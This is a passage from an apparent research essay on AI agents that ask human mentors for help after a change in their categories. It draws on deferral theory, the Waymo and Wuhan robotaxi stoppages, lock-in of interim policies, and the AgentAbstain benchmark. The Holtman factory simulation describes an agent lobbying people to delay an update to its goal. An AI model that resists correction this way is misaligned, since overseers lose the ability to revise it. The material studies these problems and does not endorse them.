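The rule for Y = 0 deals with paralysis most directly. Y is zero when every plan earns nothing under at least one of the models the agent is considering. A worst-case planner then has no reason to prefer one plan over another, so the mentor chooses.

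Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also proved a safety result about events that have never happened before. For such an event E, consider a model that is right about everything except that it predicts zero reward forever after E, and let w be the probability the agent gives that model at the start. The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

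(1 − β) / w.

This holds even if the designers can't describe E, as long as E is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. But the agent may have to be very pessimistic. If w is one in a thousand, keeping the chance below 5% requires a β of at least 0.99995. A higher β makes the agent consider more ways for a plan to go wrong. This can only lower Y, so the agent also tends to ask more questions before they taper off.

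These results hold in the limit as time goes to infinity, and they don't establish how long the agent will depend on its mentor. Cohen and Hutter point out that no general bound on the agent's losses is possible in environments that may contain traps. Their agent is also impractical to compute, and the true world-model has to be among its hypotheses from the start. The results also don't cover an agent whose goal has lost its meaning, because Cohen and Hutter's agent receives its reward as a number with each observation and never has to work out what its goal refers to.

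### How quickly the questions die away

Plaut and colleagues put a rate on the process. In their protocol, each step has a fixed order:

1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It decides whether to ask the mentor.
3. If it asks, it sees the action the mentor would take in that state.
4. It acts.

The answer arrives before the agent has to act, so asking uses up a question but doesn't delay the agent. The agent never observes its reward and learns only from the mentor's answers.

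Plaut and colleagues measure performance by regret, the difference between the mentor's and the agent's expected total reward when both start from the same place. The two can end up in different places after that. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the regret over T steps is T − 1, close to the worst possible. The aim is for both the regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks both fall towards zero.

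To ask less often, the agent has to reuse old answers in new situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′, the assumption is

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states and L is a constant. In other words, using the answer from a nearby state costs little, and the possible cost grows with distance. Their example is a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carries about the same cancer risk as a spot of 3.1 mm. If the risk in fact jumps at 3 mm, then size alone is a poor measure of similarity and a better one would put the two spots far apart.

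The agent keeps a list of the unfamiliar states it has asked about, along with the mentor's answers. In each new state, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent finds the nearest state on its list where the mentor chose that action. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and adds the answer to the list. Otherwise it takes the proposed action, though it still asks occasionally to improve the learning algorithm.

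With a suitable threshold, and leaving out constants and logarithms, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions, meaning the number of separate measurements that describe a state. This is always slower than T, but only just when n is large. The table shows what the formula gives if the constants are all 1.

| Dimensions | Exponent | Questions as a share of 1 million steps | How much longer T must be to halve that share |
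|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3% | 16 times |
| 10 | 0.955 | 53% | 4.2 million times |
| 100 | 0.995 | 93% | about 6 × 10⁶⁰ times |

The agent may need to ask many questions because it has a large space to cover. Ten answers spaced 0.1 apart cover a line of length 1. With the same spacing, a square needs 100 and a ten-dimensional cube needs 10 billion. These figures come from an upper bound, so an agent may need far fewer questions in practice. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could lower the bound a lot, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

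Some such assumptions are necessary. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) showed that even with local generalization and a mentor who can always avoid catastrophe, an agent may have to choose between asking constantly and almost certainly causing a catastrophe. The agent can avoid this choice if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn when no mistake is catastrophic.

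So the case for asking is strong where its assumptions hold, because an agent can then avoid irreversible mistakes and still become useful without constant supervision. The paper lists two weak points. The agent needs to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and a mentor may not always be available.

### What an ontology shift does to the guarantees

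Neither paper addresses a change in the agent's categories. Their assumptions suggest that such a change would do damage in several ways, but this is an inference that neither paper proves.

The measure of similarity is the most vulnerable to a change in the world model. Suppose the river agent describes each decision by the location, the water temperature and the number of native trout affected. Last year it asked whether to move trout from a warm pool to a cooler one upstream, and the river authority said yes. The genetic survey has since shown that a move similar in those three respects might put hybrids among the last pure members of a lineage.

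If the agent keeps its old features, the two moves look almost identical, so it reuses the old answer without asking. If it adds lineage as a feature, it can't measure how close the two cases are, because it has no lineage data for last year's fish. If it then treats every old answer as too distant to use, it asks about nearly everything, including moves the authority would approve under all three translations. The new features also raise n, which worsens the bound on the number of questions.

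A second problem is that the theory compares the agent with its mentor. Suppose the river authority can't choose between T1, T2 and T3, and would leave the gates shut in the meantime. An agent that copies the authority has zero regret even though the trout die. Plaut and colleagues allow for a mentor who makes poor choices, but they assume that the mentor has a definite action for every state, which may not be true of the authority after an ontology shift.

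The theory also describes one agent with one mentor, and it limits the total number of questions but not how many arrive at once. Suppose forty rivers have agents running the same software, and the survey covers all of them. The agents' old answers become doubtful in the same week. Forty agents that had each been asking one question a month could together send hundreds in a few days.

This affects the earlier calculation of whether to wait, which depends on q, the chance that waiting brings the right answer. An agent that estimates q from past experience may expect a reply within a month. If thirty-nine other agents make the same estimate and ask at the same time, most of the forty will not get a reply that soon.

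### A queue of 800 cars

In a hypothetical fleet of 800 driverless cars, remote operators can answer a total of 600 requests an hour. A car that asks for help stops until it gets an answer.

On a normal day, each car sends the operators one request every two hours. The whole fleet sends 400 an hour, so the operators have time to spare and waits are short.

Now suppose something makes the cars less certain, and each one needs help after every 15 minutes of driving. If all 800 kept moving, they would send 3,200 requests an hour. But a waiting car doesn't ask anything new, so the requests slow down as cars stop. The fleet settles where the moving cars ask exactly as fast as the operators can answer:

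cars moving = 600 requests an hour × 0.25 hours = 150.

The other 650 cars are standing still. Since 600 leave the queue each hour, a car waits an average of 650/600 hours, or about 65 minutes, for every 15 minutes it drives.

| Driving time between requests | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | nearly all | few | short |
| 1 hour | 600 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 500 | 50 minutes |
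| 15 minutes | 150 | 650 | 65 minutes |

The queue mostly clears if each car sends less than one request every 80 minutes, which comes to 600 requests an hour for 800 cars. If requests are more frequent, cars pile up. Suppose requests come at random times and average one per car every 15 minutes of driving. Fifteen minutes after the change, about half the fleet is waiting, and after half an hour 560 cars are.

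The number of cars kept moving rises only in proportion to the number of operators. Doubling the operators would keep 300 cars moving, and keeping all 800 on the road would take more than five times the current number. No company is likely to pay for that many when two thirds of the existing capacity is enough on ordinary days. Halving how often the cars send requests for help would also keep 300 moving.

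Stopped cars can also lengthen the queue, because they cause congestion, which creates more situations in which a car needs help. If the congestion shortens the driving time between requests from 15 minutes to 10, only 100 cars can move.

### The San Francisco blackout

Something like this happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) described Waymo's driverless taxis stopping in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

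Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company set up these checks during its early deployment. It reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that some signals were already dark at noon, and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 PM, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. Replies slowed, and some cars remained stopped at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM. In the invented fleet, nearly 80% of the cars would stop within the same 55 minutes.

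Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff or first responders had to retrieve it after the rest.

The count of stops is an imperfect measure of how much the waiting contributed. Waymo pointed out that some stops were caused by congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or ordinary delays such as a crowded merge, rather than dark signals. The company also noted that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be sure that a car needed the help it received. The count also ignores how long each stop lasted, so a two-minute wait counts the same as an hour-long one.

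The 1,593 stops averaged about 145 an hour over the eleven hours, or roughly two per car for the whole period. They could still paralyse part of the city because the requests were concentrated around 5 PM and a few cars in the wrong places can block many others. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal without a long stop. The trouble came from the minority of cases in which they requested human guidance.

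The city's account is less favourable. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), which reported on a Board of Supervisors hearing on 2 March 2026, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. This fits Waymo's figure of just under 4% of stops. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The authority also referred to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 were in the area, so this figure probably counts stops rather than cars.

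The surge that slowed help for the stopped cars also slowed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called it 31 times to report the cars, and one caller waited 53 minutes, KTVU reported in *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. This backup channel failed when people most needed it, and a Waymo representative admitted at the hearing that the company had not performed well.

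At the hearing, Waymo would not say how many remote operators it has for each car or how long the stopped cars blocked traffic, so outsiders cannot tell how close its operators were to capacity on an ordinary day. The filing does show that the cars coped with dark signals for hours, until requests for help exceeded what the operators could handle and cars stopped to wait for answers. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out.

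Before Waymo explained the backlog, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* considered several possible causes. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless connections, the cars might have rejected the operators' suggestions as unsafe, or the company might have handled the requests in a poor order. Waymo's account points to a shortage of answers as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out that the requests were also handled in a poor order.

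The order in which operators answer matters because cars can block one another, as some did that night. Suppose ten cars are waiting in line at an intersection. If operators answer the nine at the back first, none of them can move until the front car gets its answer. Smith warned that handling requests poorly can make delays spiral beyond what the shortage of operators alone would cause. The earlier invented queue gives the best case because it assumes that every answer gets a car moving.

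### The Wuhan stoppage

A few months later, on the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 PM, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, and some passengers reportedly stayed inside for nearly two hours, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but people hesitated to step out into heavy traffic.

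Passengers had varying success in getting help. One pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached an agent, who blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The screen had shown that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten, so the passenger got out and left. Another told reporters that the system kept cutting off the emergency call and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service.

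Nobody has publicly established the cause. Police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said they were still investigating. In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, said that the cars had lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform and that this triggered a "minimal risk" strategy, which stopped them where they were. In August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) also described the event as a cloud fault. Neither article cites an official finding.

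Baidu's service returned to three Wuhan districts in August, after a suspension of about four months. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that by early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed. A city transport official had said in April that the findings would be made public.

If the communication account is right, Wuhan was a more extreme case than San Francisco, because Baidu's cars may have been unable to reach anyone, while Waymo's cars could reach a person who was too busy to answer quickly. Hiring more operators would have shortened the wait in San Francisco, but it would not have helped a car without a connection. In the calculation about waiting, q would be zero until the connection came back.

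The two cases also had different triggers. In San Francisco, the traffic signals went dark, which changed the world for all the cars at once. In Wuhan, the suspected trigger was in a system that the cars shared. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) calls this correlated failure, in which every vehicle fails in the same way for the same reason. But Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, so if the police officer's figure is close, most of the fleet may have been unaffected or off the road. Without a published cause, it is hard to say why only some cars stopped.

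An ontology shift could come from new evidence or from a change to the agents themselves. A genetic survey would affect every river agent that read it, and a software update could change the categories of every agent running the same model. In both cases the agents would have questions on the same day, and the people who normally answer them would have had no time to prepare.

### Where the agent waits

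Traffic on a ring road keeps moving while a car waits for help, whereas the theory of asking for help assumes that nothing changes until the mentor replies. Some of the Wuhan cars stopped in middle lanes with traffic passing on both sides, and there were several rear-end collisions, according to the July commentary. Police reported no injuries.

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state that an automated car should reach when it can't continue. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. He thinks a car should not count as fully handling its own fallback if it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

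A driver who feels unwell can usually pull over before calling for help. A car can do this too if its software separates the decision to stop from the decision about where to stop. Choosing where to stop still takes some skill, and the car has to do it while something is wrong. A car that has lost its connection can look for a hard shoulder if its cameras and steering work, but even pulling over may be dangerous if it can't detect what is around it.

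After the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles and told local governments to strengthen safety reviews, as Bloomberg reported in *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). A draft national safety standard, completed in June, would require the car to work out a reasonable response using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. This shifts the decision from the operator back to the same systems whose uncertainty triggered the request for help.

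The same problem would arise for an agent managing a river. Suppose the survey results arrive while the agent is halfway through lowering a barrier or releasing water. "Leave everything where it is" would mean leaving the barrier half down, so some fish can pass and others get stuck. A better rule would be to finish or reverse the current operation before waiting. But designers have to decide which operations are safe to finish, and the answer might differ between T1 and T2.

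### When the mentor has to think

In both cities, the cars' goal kept its meaning, since they were still supposed to carry passengers safely to the same destinations. Waymo's operators could usually answer promptly, but were delayed by the number of questions. After an ontology shift, each question could also take much longer to answer.

Suppose the forty river agents all depend on one panel of biologists and officials, which can decide what "native trout" means for four rivers a year. The last agent would wait ten years for an answer. Doubling the size of the panel might not shorten the wait, because more members could take longer to agree.

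A shared trigger can help because many agents may be asking the same question. If a single ruling could cover all forty rivers, the panel would finish in three months. Similarly, an operator in San Francisco could in principle have confirmed once that the signals were out across a whole district, but a car might still have needed confirmation that a particular intersection was clear.

A single ruling on the trout might be wrong for many of the rivers. The panel could reasonably choose T1 for a river where the three lineages still live apart, and T2 for one where almost every fish is a hybrid. The agents would have to wait while the panel studied each river closely enough to find out which ones are alike.

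## How a temporary interpretation becomes permanent

Suppose the river authority tells its agent to treat all the trout as one stock while the panel's ruling is pending. This stopgap, which is close to T2, could still be in force twenty years later, even if most of the panel would have preferred T1.

A temporary interpretation could become permanent in at least five ways, which can reinforce one another. Nobody has studied them in an AI system that has been through an ontology shift. The evidence comes from simulations, chatbot records and experiments on how people choose.

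### People build plans on it

Once the agent manages the trout as one stock, the authority sells a single fishing licence for the whole river, signs contracts with angling clubs and builds a fish ladder between two tributaries. Each step makes sense under the current policy but makes a later switch to T1 more expensive.

Suppose the switch would be worth $10 million to the authority. It would cost $1 million straight away, and the cost grows by $2 million a year as licences, contracts and equipment accumulate. After t years, switching is worthwhile only if

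10 > 1 + 2t.

After four and a half years, the authority is right to keep an interpretation it would not have chosen at the start, because switching would now be too disruptive. The mistake was to leave the stopgap in place for so long while people were building on it.

### Later models and reviewers learn from it

The agent's records soon contain thousands of approved decisions that ignore lineages. Engineers train the next version of the agent on these records, and new staff learn the job from them. If the panel then asks the agent what people mean by "native trout", the answer will partly reflect the stopgap. The panel may mistake that answer for independent support for the stopgap.

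*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) presents a mathematical model of this kind of double counting. One AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, they take noisy measurements and combine them with the beliefs of those they trust. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. People treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told it earlier.

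Each time a belief travels from the people to the AI and back, its total weight is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues proved that this number determines what happens in the long run:

- If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1, everyone converges on the true value with probability 1.
- If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1, the probability that anyone does so is zero.

With 100 people and weights of 0.1 in both directions, the product of the number of people and the two weights is 1. If both weights rise to 0.2, the product is 4, and after ten round trips the earliest measurements count about a million times as much as they did at first. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they cannot outweigh the early ones. The group becomes increasingly certain of a value that depends mainly on the first few rounds.

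The theorem rules out reaching the exact truth, but the error could be small. If a hundred people measure independently, the average of their first few measurements may already be close. An interim interpretation is a worse starting point, because all the early records reflect one temporary decision. The model also assumes that a true value exists, but "native trout" may have no true meaning.

#### Simulated opinions and real conversations

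Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. Each copy played a person with an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert who read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary. The 100 copies then revised their opinions. On all four topics, opinions that had been spread out converged near one end of the scale.

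The setup made this likely because the copies had instructions on how far to trust the expert and nobody received new evidence. Language models are also imperfect substitutes for people. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that people change their beliefs less than the models do.

The team looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT and 167,062 users over a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, diversity should start to fall faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

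On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three version changes that Qiu and colleagues could test. The trends over the whole year were mixed, with diversity falling among GPT-4 users and rising among GPT-3.5-turbo users. When they looked at the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures of diversity pointed downwards after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07). They call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why diversity dropped.

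Later research gives some reasons for caution. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that information gathering fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of use in WildChat, and that trends there often differed from those in Microsoft's Bing Copilot. A gradual change in what people use a chatbot for could explain a year-long trend in diversity, but it would not easily explain a sudden change in that trend on the date of an update.

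Even a sudden change should be checked against other dates. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) overturned Liu's earlier finding that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. The similarity measure had been responding to comment length. Once Liu controlled for length, the release date looked no different from more than two thousand other dates.

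Some evidence also points against a general loss of diversity. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction and found that vocabulary had widened, although shared four-word phrases had become about a tenth more common in recent years. But vocabulary can widen while ideas narrow, as *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found in groups of language models that talked only to one another. The paper leaves open what effect adding people would have.

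AI output, one side of the loop, does seem to be getting less varied. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that models' answers to open-ended prompts had become more alike over three years. In a simulation of 100 authors, *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) found that repeatedly updating a shared model made their writing less diverse, but that personalising the updates preserved more of the variety. Qiu and colleagues object that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Separate models for forty rivers might preserve the differences between the rivers, but each model might still make its own river's stopgap permanent.

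#### Copying earlier choices

A stopgap can also spread if each agent looks at what earlier agents decided. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 language models and 48 newly written songs. Each agent chose four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents chose independently. Sixteen other groups of 720 agents each could see how many recommendations each song already had, and in half of these groups the most popular songs were also listed first.

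Agents in the independent group inherited nothing, so their choices show their own preferences. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices in the groups with sorted lists predicted later popularity better than these independent preferences did. An earlier experiment with people found a similar early effect, but in 15 of 16 groups people's later choices moved back towards their independent preferences. The language models showed no consistent correction.

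More capable models tended to herd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result on one measure. Newer models may therefore do better, but groups that herded less did not always correct themselves. The comparison with people is rough because the human participants listened to and downloaded songs, while the models read lyrics.

Adding more AI reviewers may not help if they all learned from the same records. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) found that groups of language models that started mostly wrong settled confidently on a wrong answer. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference. In the few suitable cases, the majority outvoted a correct minority 71–100% of the time.

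A single model can create a similar loop when engineers train it on whichever answer it gives most often. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) offers a way to estimate, before training, how likely the model is to settle on a different answer to each question than its current most common one. Designers could use such estimates to identify which early answers are likely to stick.

### Acting on it removes the alternatives

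Some decisions under an interim interpretation cannot be reversed at any price. Suppose the agent opens the barriers when the three lineages are equally common, and the fish then mate at random. A fish belongs to a pure lineage only if all its ancestors at the time of opening came from that lineage. After g generations it has 2^g such ancestors, if none appears twice in its family tree, so the share of pure fish is

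3 × (1/3)^(2^g).

This is 33% after one generation, 4% after two and 0.05% after three. By then T1 has almost nothing left to protect.

Real trout would probably mix more slowly, because many return to breed in the stream where they hatched. If 5% of the matings of pure fish crossed lineages each generation, the pure share would halve in about 14 generations. Slower mixing leaves more time to change course, but it also makes the loss easier to miss.

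The authority loses evidence as well as options. Once the lineages have mixed, biologists cannot test whether one of them survives warm water better than the others. If the agent counts only the total number of trout, its records will not show that a lineage is disappearing, and the annual report may even look encouraging because the hybrids are thriving.

The song experiment offers some evidence that gathering more information weakens this effect. Agents could recommend only songs they had already picked by title, so a song that started poorly had few chances to recover. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick twelve titles instead of four, the groups stayed closer to their independent preferences and their results varied less. The river agent could similarly keep sampling each lineage while managing them as one stock. Sampling would show how the policy was affecting the lineages, but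 a lost lineage, unlike an unpopular song, would not be available to a later agent.

### Reviewers favour what is in place

Suppose the panel meets while all three translations are still possible. It may favour T2 simply because T2 is already in force. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) tested for this kind of preference by giving a questionnaire to 486 students. Some students saw a decision's options with none marked as the current arrangement, while others were told that one of them was.

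In one question, students chose how to divide a safety budget between cars and highways. When none of the four options was presented as the current split, 18% chose to give 70% to cars and 30% to highways. That share was 52% when 70/30 was the current split and 16% when a different split was.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser combined the results for six questions into a rough rule. If a share N of people would choose an option on an equal footing, then

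- 0.17 + 0.83N choose it when it is the status quo;
- 0.83N choose it when something else is.

If reviewers starting afresh would split equally between T1, T2 and T3, the rule gives 45% to whichever is in force and 28% to each of the others. If T2 is in force, it could narrowly win with only 20% support among fresh reviewers, as long as the rest split evenly between T1 and T3. These numbers are only a rough estimate of the effect's size, because a panel of biologists may behave differently from students filling in a questionnaire.

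Another question was closer to the river authority's problem. Students played a water commissioner who had to divide water between a town and its farmers during a shortage. In an earlier drought, their predecessor had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, depending on the version of the question. The students gave the town an average of 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet, respectively. They departed from the inherited policy a good deal, but the gap between their lowest and highest averages was still about a quarter of the gap between the lowest and highest starting points.

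The students had no money at stake, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in Harvard employees' health plan choices. In 1986, 9.8% of new enrollees chose the long-established Blue Cross plan, while 31.0% of other enrollees were in it. New enrollees were generally younger, but the gap between recent and long-standing members appeared in every age group they compared. Only about 4% of members changed plans that year.

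Some who stayed may have had good reasons, such as wanting to keep their doctor. When a cheaper version of the Blue Cross plan became available, 466 members moved to it in a year. This suggests that people accept a modified version of what they have more readily than something new. A panel might likewise add a few protections for lineages to T2 without seriously considering T1.

More than thirty years later, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans in *Revisiting the status quo bias*. They found the bias in choices about the safety budget, investments and jobs, but little evidence of it in the choice of a car's colour. They note that changing the colour has almost no drawbacks and a predictable result, whereas people may imagine drawbacks to changing jobs that the question does not mention. So some of what looks like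 bias may be a sensible response to expected drawbacks.

AI reviewers may have the same problem. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) found that people choosing through a chatbot favoured the status quo, and that language models told to act like people did the same. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models for a group of biases that includes status quo bias, anchoring and sunk-cost effects. The biases shifted the models' answers by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, and prompts meant to reduce them lowered accuracy. The result does not show how much of the shift came from status quo bias.

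### The agent does not prepare for revision

An agent that accepts a new goal without resistance can still make the change harder to carry out. Holtman (2020) simulated this in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* with an agent that runs a car factory. The agent initially earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After its sixth step, people normally update its goal so that it loses 2 points for each petrol car. At each step, it can build ten cars of either kind, or nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby people to delay the update.

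An ordinary agent often lobbies, and if its lobbying is effective enough, the update never happens. Holtman's agent has a safety layer that makes it indifferent to updates. When its goal changes, it receives a one-time adjustment to its reward:

V(old goal) − V(new goal).

V is the total future reward the agent could expect if it pursued that goal from then on. The adjustment offsets whatever the agent would gain or lose from the update, so lobbying has no benefit, and in this simulation the agent never lobbies.

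The same adjustment makes the agent plan as though its current goal will last forever, even though its world model correctly predicts the update. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness". In one test, the agent can pause production for one step to install equipment that raises its output from 10 to 16 petrol cars per step. The agent loses 20 points by pausing and gains an extra 12 points for each step it uses the equipment, so it needs two steps to make up the loss. If the opportunity comes at step six, the agent installs the equipment just before the update and never uses it.

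In another test, the machinery for electric cars breaks at step ten unless the agent services it at step three. Petrol cars are worth more under the current goal, so the agent skips the service. After the update, it builds electric cars for three steps, until the machinery fails and the factory stands idle.

Suppose the panel plans to announce its ruling in the spring. A river agent with this design might similarly spend the winter building another fish ladder for T2 and neglect the barriers needed for T1. The authority could still change the agent's goal in the spring, but it would have to pursue the new goal with a more expensive and less capable system.

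Holtman corrected the maintenance problem by adding a penalty of 10,000 points for losing the ability to build electric cars. This works when designers know which goal may come next. For other cases, Holtman suggests penalties that preserve the ability to pursue a wide range of goals, an approach much like Turner and colleagues' use of auxiliary goals. The river authority could include translations T1, T2 and T3, but it might miss one that nobody has thought of yet.

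The agent's blindness to a coming revision also makes it less likely to resist. An agent that takes the revision into account can prepare for it, but it can also try to prevent it. Holtman compares the indifferent agent to a government office that keeps awarding grants under the current policy until the day the policy changes. Similarly, a project team that ignores the risk of cancellation will not spend its budget on lobbying managers to keep the project alive. Indifference is not a complete safeguard, however. In a second simulation, where people would attack the factory if the update seemed to have failed, the indifferent agent sometimes lobbied.

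These simulations use a specially designed agent with perfect knowledge of a very simple world, so they don't show whether trained language models become harder to revise. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that, past a certain point, changing a model's established preferences will take more retraining and do more damage to its other abilities. It proposes ways to test the prediction but treats it as a hypothesis.

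### Reasons to keep an interim interpretation

A long-lasting interpretation is not necessarily a mistake, because people need stable rules to plan. If the authority reconsidered the meaning of "native trout" every year, nobody could safely invest in either a fish ladder for T2 or separate hatcheries for T1.

An interpretation may also last because it works. Xiao and colleagues describe several rational reasons for keeping the status quo. An earlier choice may have survived many people's scrutiny, and looking for a slightly better one can take more effort than the improvement is worth. The processes that preserve a bad answer can also preserve a good one, as in *One Axis, No Brake*, where groups that started mostly right converged on the truth.

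Constant revision could be worse than settling on either T1 or T2. An authority that opens the barriers one season and closes them the next can damage both the lineages, which start to mix while the barriers are open, and the total population, which is cut off from cold water when they close. A revision can also reverse an improvement. Holtman points out that people could change the factory's goal back to making petrol cars, and the agent would not stop them.

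### A test for lock-in

The age of an interpretation does not show whether it is locked in. Two questions are more useful:

1. Would people who did not inherit it choose it today?
2. Could the authority still change it at a reasonable cost?

| | Change is still affordable | Change is too costly or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers would choose it | Justified persistence | Justified now, but hard to correct if that changes |
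| Newcomers would reject it | Neglect, which a review can correct | Lock-in |

The authority could answer the first question by showing the three translations to a new panel without revealing which is in force. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equal-footing questions, Harvard's new enrollees and the independent song group provide similar comparisons.

But a panel of newcomers would still be judging the river as the agent has left it. If the agent has already mixed most of the fish, the panel may choose T2 because there is little left for T1 to protect. The authority should therefore also ask what the panel would have chosen for the river as it was when the hold began. If the answers differ, the interim policy has helped create the conditions that favor keeping it. T2 may still be the best choice now, but the panel's preference for it would not show that the original stopgap was right.

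For the second question, the authority should compare the future cost of switching with the future benefit. It should ignore money already spent on a fish ladder, since it can't recover that money either way. It should also estimate how soon the answer will change, because a policy that is practical to reverse this year may no longer be after two more generations of trout.

Waymo's confirmation checks are a small real-world example of a precaution that outlasted the conditions it suited. They dated from early deployment and, according to Waymo, had worked in smaller power outages, so the company may have had little reason to review them. It announced only after the San Francisco blackout that it was adapting them to its current fleet size.

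Waymo said the old checks needed to change, so they probably fail the first question. They pass the second, because the company was introducing a software update within a week of the blackout, so they are a case of neglect rather than lock-in. The checks were only an operating rule, which limits the comparison with an unsettled goal.

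## False alarms and adversaries who trigger the fallback

Each unnecessary hold prevents useful work and gives a stopgap such as T2 another chance to become permanent. Nobody has measured how well agents recognise an ontology shift, but researchers have measured how well language-model agents decide when to stop during ordinary computer tasks and how easily someone else can make them stop.

### How well agents decide when nobody interferes

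Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks for *AgentAbstain* to test whether agents stop when they should. The two tasks in a pair use the same simulated software and differ in one detail. In one task, the agent should do the job. In the other, a change to the instruction, the data or the available tools gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask for clarification. For example, one instruction asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the version where the agent should stop, the file's details give the year as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025.

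An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the details and acts with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

None of the 17 models reached 60%. The two best were practically tied, but they made opposite kinds of mistake.

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should stop | Both right |
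|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

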